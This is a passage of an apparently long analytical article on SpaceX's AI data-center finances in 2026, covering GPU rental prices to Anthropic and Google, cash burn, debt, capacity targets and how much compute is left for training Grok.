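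Starlink still earns most of SpaceX's profit. Its segment had operating income of $2.37 billion in the third quarter, out of $2.79 billion for the whole company, Gerut reported.

### How a segment can make a profit and burn cash

A company pays for chips up front, but depreciation spreads their cost over several years in its accounts. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips that last five years, rents them out for $4 billion a year, and spends $1 billion a year on electricity and staff. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

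| | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Running costs | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Depreciation | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Profit | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cash spent on chips | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Change in cash | −7 | 3 | 5 |

The company reports a $1 billion profit in the first year, even though it has $7 billion less in the bank. Over five years, total profit equals the total gain in cash. But if the company buys a bigger batch of chips every year, it can report profits while running short of cash for a long time.

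The profit also depends on a guess about how long the chips will last. If they are worthless after three years, the company will have collected $12 billion in rent and spent $13 billion, a loss of $1 billion. But it will have reported a profit in each of the first two years if it was still assuming then that the chips would last five years.

SpaceX is buying more equipment with each round of spending. In the second quarter, its AI segment had an operating loss of $1.26 billion but positive adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX stock falls 8% as first earnings beat is overshadowed* (2026). Adjusted EBITDA is a measure of earnings that leaves out depreciation and some other costs, so customers were paying enough to cover most of the segment's day-to-day costs, but not the depreciation of its equipment. Neither measure includes the $15.8 billion the segment spent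 on equipment and buildings that quarter, except for the small part that had already started to depreciate.

In *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*, Peers put SpaceX's cash burn for the quarter at $16 billion, about twice its revenue. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) found that cash from operations covered 155% of capital spending at Microsoft, 39% at CoreWeave and 12% at SpaceX. The periods differ slightly, and SpaceX's figure is for the first half of 2026, when it had collected only two months of reduced rent from Anthropic. Its percentage should be higher for the second half, though its capital spending has also grown.

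The third-quarter profit could easily disappear. If the $16.4 billion of AI capital spending that quarter buys equipment that lasts five years, it will add about $0.8 billion to costs every quarter once the equipment is running, almost twice the segment's operating income. SpaceX needs new rent to cover this added cost, and some is coming, including Google's full fee, which is worth $2.76 billion a quarter.

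### The price per GPU-hour

The usual way to compare GPU rents is by the price of one GPU for one hour. A month has about 730 hours, so Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs give it about 237 million GPU-hours a month under the June terms. At a monthly fee of $1.25 billion, that works out to $5.27 per GPU-hour. Google pays $920 million for about 80 million GPU-hours, or $11.46 each.

Newer chips probably explain more than half of this gap. About 220,000 of Anthropic's GPUs are most likely at the original Colossus, where many of the chips are older. If each of the other 105,000 does the work of two H100s, Anthropic pays about $3.98 an hour for the computing power of one H100. If all of Google's chips are also twice as fast as an H100, Google pays $5.73, which is 44% more than Anthropic, compared with 117% more before the adjustment. Epoch AI estimates that the newer chips are more than twice as fast as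 an H100, which would narrow the gap further.

Several things could account for the rest:

- Google may be getting more processors and memory with each GPU.
- Anthropic rents about three times as many GPUs, and large customers usually get a discount.
- Most of Anthropic's chips were already running and awkward to use for Grok, while SpaceX probably had to build new capacity for Google.
- Anthropic signed a month earlier, when SpaceX had no other large tenant and was about to sell shares.

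It is also possible that Anthropic pays different prices for its old and new chips. If it pays Google's price of $11.46 an hour for each of the 105,000 newer ones, the other 220,000 cost it about $2.31 an hour each. That would be within the $2 to $3 an hour that neoclouds typically charged for an H100 in 2025.

Prices from 2025 are a poor guide to the market in late 2026, because demand has grown so much since then. The premium Anthropic pays for short-term compute is better evidence, and most or all of that compute probably comes from SpaceX. SpaceX therefore seems to charge well above the long-term market rate, and would probably have to cut its prices to get tenants to sign firmer contracts.

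SpaceX has not said how many chips Reflection AI gets. At Google's price, $150 million a month would pay for about 18,000.

### Did Colossus II pay for itself in a month?

PitchBook, a research firm that Morningstar owns, made the most optimistic claim about these contracts. It found that an early draft of SpaceX's S-1 put the cost of building the first two clusters of Colossus II at $2.7 million per megawatt, a figure that later versions left out. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* reports that PitchBook compared this cost with Anthropic's payments of $1.25 billion a month and concluded that SpaceX would recover its AI capital spending "in under a month", or in 2.2 months if the true cost was double.

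The two payback times are slightly inconsistent, since half of 2.2 months is 1.1 months. A much bigger problem is that the $2.7 million does not include the chips.

The confidential draft of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated March 30, calls the $2.7 million "data center construction costs" and compares it with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million per megawatt. Elsewhere in the draft, SpaceX cites the research firm SemiAnalysis and writes that a typical AI company spends about 30% of its total on construction, which covers the building's shell, its electrical and mechanical systems and the grid connection, and the other 70% on processors and other critical computing equipment. The $2.7 million may also leave out the gas turbines and batteries, because the draft lists power infrastructure costs separately from construction.

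SpaceX's low construction cost is still impressive if the number is right, but construction is the smaller part of the total cost. If $12.3 million per megawatt is 30% of the normal cost, a whole data center normally costs $41 million per megawatt, including $28.7 million for chips and other equipment. SpaceX buys its chips from Nvidia like other companies, so I expect it to pay close to $28.7 million per megawatt for that part.

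 That brings SpaceX's total to about $31.4 million per megawatt, almost twelve times the figure PitchBook used.

The answer from SpaceX's accounts is similar. SpaceX put about $58.8 billion into AI capital spending from 2023 to September 2026 and had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that period, which works out at $34.6 million per megawatt. From April to September 2026, it spent $32.3 billion and added 0.7 gigawatts, or about $46 million per megawatt. The second figure is probably too high, because some of the money went on capacity that had not opened by September.

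PitchBook's numbers imply that Anthropic's chips use about 500 megawatts. This estimate is reasonable because Anthropic announced more than 300 megawatts at the original Colossus, and the roughly 105,000 newer chips would need about 190 megawatts if each draws as much power as Google's.

SpaceX also has to pay running costs out of the rent. Chkaiban's early estimate of the Anthropic deal implied running costs of at most $1.5 billion a year for the original Colossus. Scaled up to 325,000 GPUs, that is about $2.2 billion a year, which leaves SpaceX $12.8 billion of the $15 billion annual rent. The table shows the payback time for each estimate of the data centers' cost.

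| Basis for the cost | Cost per megawatt | Cost of 500 megawatts | Payback from all the rent | Payback after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction only | $2.7 million | $1.35 billion | 1.1 months | 1.3 months |
| Construction plus chips at the benchmark price | $31.4 million | $15.7 billion | 13 months | 15 months |
| All AI capital spending to September 2026 | $34.6 million | $17.3 billion | 14 months | 16 months |
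| Spending and capacity added, April to September 2026 | $46 million | $23 billion | 18 months | 22 months |

These estimates leave out interest and taxes, and they treat old and new chips as equally expensive. Even so, they show that the Anthropic deal is lucrative, as PitchBook said, though its payback time was off by a factor of more than ten. If the chips last five years and SpaceX keeps them all rented, it needs about $1.90 to $2.40 per GPU-hour to recover its costs before interest. Anthropic's price could fall by more than half and still cover those costs.

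The bigger risk is that the chips sit idle. Anthropic's minimum payment under the June terms, about $6.6 billion, was less than half of what its share of the data centers probably cost. At the same rates, Google's 110,000 chips would have cost between $6.3 billion and $9.2 billion, also more than its minimum payment of $5.5 billion. If either customer left early, SpaceX would need another tenant, or a profitable use of its own for the chips, to recover the rest of its money.

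It isn't clear why SpaceX dropped the figure. By June, SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) said only that construction costs for Colossus II were "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". SpaceX also removed a claim that it had built the site eight times faster than the benchmark. Companies often tone down such comparisons before a share sale for fear of lawsuits. That seems more likely than that SpaceX wanted to hide how profitable the data centers were, since it was trying to attract investors.

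### How SpaceX pays for the construction

SpaceX has raised most of the money from investors and lenders. It ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities after that month's share sale and a $25 billion bond sale, its first large one.

The bonds fall due between 2031 and 2056 and pay interest of 5.35% to 6.65% a year, so they cost SpaceX between $1.3 billion and $1.7 billion annually. Investors placed nearly $89 billion of orders for them in June. Tunguz found that by August 5, the day after SpaceX's second-quarter results, all of them traded below face value. The 2031 bonds had fallen to about 98 cents on the dollar and the 2056 bonds to 90. SpaceX pays the same interest whatever the bonds' price, but a lower price means lenders want a higher return. At 90 cents, the 2056 bonds yielded about 7.5%, and SpaceX would have had to offer close to that to sell more of them.

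SpaceX has also leased equipment from people close to the company. xAI rented Nvidia chips from an investment vehicle run by Valor Equity Partners, whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Like a loan, such a lease spreads the cost of the chips over several years, and most of that cost does not appear as capital spending when the chips arrive. Because a SpaceX director has ties to the lessor, shareholders have a reason to check whether the rent was fair.

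Tunguz notes that SpaceX's cash capital spending for the first half also left out $5.5 billion in purchases it had yet to pay for and $3.9 billion in purchases it had financed in other ways. Including them would reduce the share of spending that its operations covered to below 12%.

In the fall, SpaceX arranged a much larger loan, of $40 billion, backed by Nvidia chips. On October 23, Bloomberg reported that the price was being renegotiated because of turmoil in the credit markets, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). The same article cites a Semafor report that put the expected yield at 7.75% for the debt and 8.3% for its lowest-rated portion. SpaceX got the loan, which Musk said is for GPUs that the company expects in the first half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs*.

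Interest on $40 billion at 7.75% would be $3.1 billion a year, about what Anthropic owes for one month at its new full fee. SpaceX can easily afford the interest while its tenants stay. Repaying the $40 billion is harder, because the chips lose value every year and SpaceX has to find the money before they are obsolete.

### Spending still to come

SpaceX's spending plans have grown quickly. In August, it expected capital spending to stay at around $18 billion a quarter for the rest of the year, according to a CNBC report that Tunguz cites. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that on October 20, Johnsen told analysts it would reach $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter. SpaceX had already spent $48.1 billion in the first nine months, so the total for 2026 would be $83 billion to $88 billion, compared with the roughly $70 billion analysts had expected.

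Gerut cites average forecasts that SpaceX's capital spending will reach $197.4 billion in 2028 and that its debt will reach $350 billion in 2029. At a rate of 7%, interest on that debt would be about $25 billion a year, more than SpaceX's revenue in 2025. Analysts expect Starlink's segment to account for only $22.8 billion of the 2028 spending. These forecasts predate Johnsen's announcement, so analysts may have raised them since.

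SpaceX expects revenue to grow quickly as well. It forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026). That is well above the $25 billion a quarter needed to meet its $100 billion target.

The known contracts can't produce that much. If the unnamed fourth customer is a separate company, the four customers would pay about $15.9 billion a quarter at full fees, including Anthropic's larger commitment. Dolphin Research's estimates for Cursor, Grok, Starlink and the space business add at most $11.5 billion, and advertising on X adds about $0.5 billion. The total is about $28 billion, at least $5 billion short of the forecast. If the fourth customer is Anthropic, the shortfall is more than $8 billion. SpaceX has probably signed more rental contracts, or expects to.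 Its third-quarter filing mentions additional cloud agreements for capacity it is still preparing.

The forecast also makes it harder to identify the fourth customer. A separate company paying $3.3 billion a quarter would provide only 9% or 10% of SpaceX's revenue, so it might fall just below the level at which SpaceX has to list a customer.

### What a weaker market would do

Investors began to doubt this spending in the summer. SpaceX's shares fell almost 14% the day after its August results, to $108, a fifth below the offering price. In Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, Melissa Otto of the research firm Visible Alpha said there was growing concern that AI infrastructure would not earn a return "in line with the level of cash needed". The third-quarter profit helped lift the shares 8% on October 20, which valued the company at $2.17 trillion,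 more than at the offering. AI shares fell sharply across the market in November.

A lower share price does not take cash from SpaceX, but it makes growth more expensive. SpaceX bought Cursor entirely with shares, and at a lower share price it would have to give up a larger part of the company for a similar purchase. It can still borrow, as the $40 billion loan shows, but at a higher rate than it paid in June.

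Tighter lending could even help SpaceX for a while, because it would hurt the neoclouds more. The research firm Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030, according to EconoTimes.

The advantage would not last if the lenders were right about demand. Gartner also estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion through 2030 and will get at most $3.6 trillion in revenue from AI. Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, argues the boom can pay off only if businesses outside the technology industry buy enough AI products. If those businesses bought less and the investors who back SpaceX's tenants invested less, SpaceX could lose tenants just as its loans became more expensive. The chips backing its $40 billion of debt would also be worth less.

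## Is there enough capacity for both the customers and Grok?

SpaceX probably has enough compute to serve its tenants and keep training Grok if most of the chips it plans to install in the last quarter of 2026 arrive. By the end of the year, the known contracts would take up roughly half of its capacity. The other half may not be enough for Grok to catch up with the leading models, and SpaceX may not keep it all for Grok.

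### What the tenants have taken

SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts of nameplate compute at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the planned 660,000 GPUs would bring the total to nearly 1.44 million, which implies SpaceX had about 780,000 in late September.

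GPU counts are public only for the original Anthropic contract and the Google contract. The remaining counts in the table are estimates based on the fees and assume the other customers pay Google's price of about $8,400 per GPU per month. The table also assumes each newer GPU draws two kilowatts, the figure in SpaceX's S-1 for the GB300s at Colossus II.

| | GPUs | Megawatts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
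| Installed at the end of September | 780,000 | 1,700 | Reported |
| Planned for the end of December | 1,440,000 | 2,500 to 3,000 | SpaceX's targets |
| Anthropic, June terms | 325,000 | 500 | GPUs disclosed |
| Anthropic, added since June | 220,000 | 440 | Estimated from the fee |
| Google | 110,000 | 220 | GPUs disclosed |
| Reflection AI | 18,000 | 40 | Estimated from the fee |
| Unnamed customer, if not Anthropic | 133,000 | 270 | Estimated from the fee |
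| Total promised | 670,000 to 810,000 | 1,200 to 1,470 | |
| Left for SpaceX in December | 630,000 to 770,000 | 1,000 to 1,800 | |

The biggest unknown is how many chips the fourth contract covers. If that customer pays the average price in Anthropic's original contract, which included many older chips, it gets about 290,000 GPUs instead of 133,000. A price closer to Google's is more likely, because Johnsen said in August that the economics were improving for SpaceX with each agreement.

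The figures for installed GPUs and power don't quite match. If the roughly 220,000 GPUs at the original Colossus use about 300 megawatts and the other 560,000 draw two kilowatts each, the total is about 1.4 gigawatts, not the 1.7 SpaceX gives. SpaceX may include more supporting equipment in its power figure, or it may have chips that Morales's total leaves out. Depending on the explanation, tenants had between half and two-thirds of SpaceX's capacity at the end of September, assuming Google's chips arrived on time.

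SpaceX rented out its oldest chips first, which limited the loss for Grok. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus II had the computing power of 556,000 H100s in April, before the rentals began. The original Colossus had roughly another 200,000. By the end of September, SpaceX had perhaps 280,000 GPUs left, but nearly all of them were newer chips, each worth about two and a half H100s. Together they had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, not much less than in April.

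Grok now has to share that capacity with Cursor. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes Cursor's April agreement with SpaceX as a swap of compute for data and intellectual property, not a cash lease. If so, Cursor paid SpaceX little or no rent before the acquisition. Cursor did provide training data, which SpaceX used for Grok 4.5.

### What the 11% measured

Many articles about the Anthropic deal, such as Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, mention that xAI was using only 11% of its chips. Read literally, Mujtaba's headline means almost 490,000 GPUs were idle.

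Mujtaba's source, The Information, instead reported that xAI's "Model Flops Utilization" was about 11%, according to someone who had seen an internal memo. Business Insider was the first to report on the memo.

Model FLOPs Utilization, or MFU, is the useful arithmetic that chips do as a share of their theoretical maximum. If a GPU can do 1,000 trillion calculations a second and a training run gets 110 trillion useful ones out of it, its MFU is 11%, even if the GPU is busy training Grok all day. The rest of its time goes to waiting for data from memory or other GPUs, or repeating work after a crash.

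No developer gets close to 100%. Mujtaba puts one of Meta and Google at 43% and the other at 46%. If those figures are comparable with xAI's, the two companies got about four times as much work from each chip as xAI did, so xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs trained models about as fast as 125,000 would have at Meta or Google.

If most of Colossus had been idle, SpaceX could have rented out the idle chips without taking computing power from Grok. If the chips were busy but inefficient, renting them out did take computing power from Grok, though less than the number of chips suggests. SpaceX could make up for that loss by writing better software, since doubling MFU from 11% to 22% would help training as much as doubling the number of GPUs.

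Low efficiency also helps explain why a competitor would pay so much to rent these chips. A GPU is worth more to a company that can get more work out of it, so Anthropic could pay SpaceX more than SpaceX was earning by running Grok on the same chip and still profit.

Colossus probably also had some idle chips, but the evidence for that doesn't come from the 11% figure. SpaceX's S-1 called the capacity it rented to Anthropic "unused", and Tom's Hardware cites reports that Colossus may have had more capacity than Grok's users needed. Nobody has published what share of Colossus's chips were switched off.

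Tom's Hardware also reports that Colossus's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training Grok. In a large training run, the GPUs exchange results after every step, so the slowest chips set the pace. If half of them finish a step in one second and the others take two, the faster chips are idle half the time. Inference mostly avoids this problem, because the few chips that handle a request can all be the same type.

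"Unsuitable" is probably too strong, since xAI trained earlier versions of Grok at Colossus. But a site that is slow and awkward for training could still be good for serving Claude, and SpaceX gave up less by renting out Colossus than it would have by renting out the same number of chips at Colossus II.

### Grok since the rentals began

In late May, Musk said that V9, a new underlying model for Grok, had finished training. It has 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model then answering most Grok requests on X, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). SpaceX built Grok 4.5 on V9, then trained it further on data from Cursor. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported the public release on July 9.

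Musk wrote in June that SpaceX's own early tests put Grok 4.5 "close to, perhaps exceeding" Anthropic's Claude Opus, but he did not name the version of Opus. He also promised a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year. On the August call, Shotwell said that Grok's token consumption, a measure of how much text a model reads and writes, had tripled after the July release, but she gave no starting figure.

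In November, after Grok 4.5 came out, Musk was still telling employees that SpaceX was behind. He had promised Grok 5 by the end of the year.

I doubt that the rentals are the main reason Grok is behind.

 xAI was already behind in the spring, when it had one of the largest collections of GPUs of any AI developer and no large tenants. The departures of researchers and engineers also began before the tenants had taken much capacity. An AI developer that loses so many of its experts will probably get less out of its chips, however many it has.

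Musk guesses that training Grok will take about 10% of SpaceX's compute. If SpaceX meets its target, that will be 250 to 300 megawatts at the end of 2026, about as much as xAI's entire capacity at the end of 2024. This is enough to keep releasing new models.

Grok's training share may not be enough to overtake Anthropic. By the estimates above, Anthropic will rent more than 900 megawatts from SpaceX in December, at least three times that share, and Anthropic also has several other large suppliers. Much of Anthropic's compute goes to answering users' requests, so the comparison exaggerates its advantage in training. Still, SpaceX itself has linked the quality of AI to compute, and under Musk's plan it would use most of its own compute for purposes other than training Grok.

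### Targets for 2026 and 2027

SpaceX raised its targets between August and October, so figures in the press differ according to when the article appeared.

| Source | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, August 4 | Over 2 gigawatts | Closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 |
| Morales, September 25 | Nearly 1.44 million GPUs | Not given |
| SpaceX, October 20 | 2.5 to 3 gigawatts | 13 gigawatts or more |

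The September and October targets for 2026 agree. On the October call, SpaceX said it was bringing roughly 200,000 GB300s online a month. In a later answer, two of the three transcripts that Cape Fear Advisors read give 220,000 a month, and the third gives 20,000, which is clearly a mistake. Three months at 220,000 makes the 660,000 GPUs that Morales reported. At two kilowatts each, they would add 1.3 gigawatts to the 1.7 that SpaceX had in September, for a total of 3.

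SpaceX would have to build much faster to get there, adding 0.8 to 1.3 gigawatts in the fourth quarter after only 0.3 in the third. Transcripts differ on whether SpaceX said in October that it expected to end that month with 2.2 gigawatts or nearly 2. Cape Fear Advisors thinks the lower figure fits the delivery rate better.

Satellite evidence doesn't yet show a large increase in capacity at the main site, Colossus II. On November 6, Epoch AI put the site at about 946 megawatts, the same as in June. It expected the next large increase, to about 1.5 gigawatts, in February 2027, when a third building is due. But its estimates can lag behind construction. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that SpaceX finished a new Colossus II building called MiniHard in about five months. If MiniHard is the third building,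 the site is ahead of Epoch AI's schedule.

The target for 2027 is far more ambitious. SpaceX would have to add at least 10 gigawatts in a year. Installing 200,000 to 220,000 GB300s a month would add only about 3.4 to 5.3 gigawatts over the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues think 13 gigawatts is possible. They count 3.6 gigawatts already under construction and say they have identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity, including data centers on SpaceX's Starbase rocket campus in Texas. But the sites they have identified may still be a long way from running, and Knuhtsen and colleagues describe the plan as roughly equal to all the data center capacity Google has built since 1999.

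Musk has announced capacity too early in the past. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that he said Colossus II had reached 1 gigawatt when satellite images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 239 megawatts in January 2026 and close to a gigawatt by mid-June. Musk was several months early, but SpaceX did build nearly all the capacity he had announced.

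A similar delay in 2027 would hurt the revenue forecasts but not necessarily the existing tenants. If SpaceX built only half of its target, it would have 6.5 gigawatts, more than four times what the known contracts require.

### Power and chips

SpaceX plans to build more power and cooling than it needs, because GPUs cost far more than the equipment around them and it doesn't want them to sit idle for lack of electricity. On the August call, Musk said SpaceX had projects that would supply 20 gigawatts by the end of 2027. He expected about a quarter of them to run late, which would leave about 15 gigawatts.

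Much of this power will come from gas that SpaceX burns on site. Morales reported that SpaceX was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its new GPUs fully online. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX casts its own turbine blades. It is also installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries at Colossus II, enough to run the site's current computing equipment for about six hours.

Knuhtsen and colleagues write that xAI used truck-mounted turbines to get around both the grid and the permitting process. Residents have complained about the noise, and the dispute has led to a lawsuit in Mississippi. SpaceX has been trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle the complaints and partly to house construction workers. If a court or regulator limited the turbines, Grok and the tenants at Colossus II could both lose capacity, because they depend on the same power supply.

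SpaceX is short of workers as well. EconoTimes reports that an internal email in early October offered employees a 20% pay premium for six-week assignments at the Memphis and Southaven sites.

Chips will probably be harder to get than power. SpaceX has decided to build only with Nvidia hardware, and Musk said it would receive "a very significant percent" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that SpaceX's chip purchases would have to equal 29% to 58% of Nvidia's current annualized revenue, while Nvidia's largest direct customer now accounts for 16%. Nvidia would have to grow very quickly or sell SpaceX chips that other large customers want.

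The memory shortage that Musk expects to keep rents high would also limit how many GPUs Nvidia can make for SpaceX. Even if the chips are available, reaching 13 gigawatts would cost at least $225 billion in 2027 alone, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

SpaceX plans to get around limits on land and power by putting data centers in orbit. In August, Musk moved the first launches up from 2028 to 2027. Each satellite, called Starmind, would carry a version of Nvidia's NVL72, a computer with 72 GPUs. If those GPUs draw two kilowatts each, a gigawatt would take about 7,000 satellites. SpaceX had roughly 10,200 Starlink satellites in orbit at the end of June. Launching that many Starminds would depend on Starship, which as of August had not yet carried satellites to their operational orbit. Orbital data centers are therefore unlikely to relieve a shortage in 2027, and they need the same scarce chips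 as the ones on the ground.

### Who would go short

If SpaceX still had only 1.7 gigawatts in December and delivered all the capacity it had promised customers, it would have about 230 to 500 megawatts left. It could keep training Grok with 10% of its total capacity, or 170 megawatts, but that might leave as little as 60 megawatts for answering users of Grok and Cursor.

SpaceX also seems to be planning more rentals than the table includes, because its revenue forecast for the first quarter of 2027 contains an unexplained $5 billion to $8 billion or more. If that money comes from rent at Google's price, tenants will need another 200,000 to 320,000 GPUs, bringing their total to about 1.85 gigawatts of capacity. That is more than SpaceX had in September and 60% to 75% of what it plans to have in December.

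SpaceX has a strong financial reason to give tenants priority. Dolphin Research estimated that by December, Grok and Cursor together would earn $14 billion to $16 billion a year, or about $8 to $16 per watt of the 1.0 to 1.8 gigawatts that SpaceX would have left. Google pays about $50 per watt. The comparison slightly favors renting, because some of SpaceX's remaining chips train future models that may earn more later. But Musk has told employees to judge chips by how much money they earn, and by that test SpaceX should rent out even more of them.
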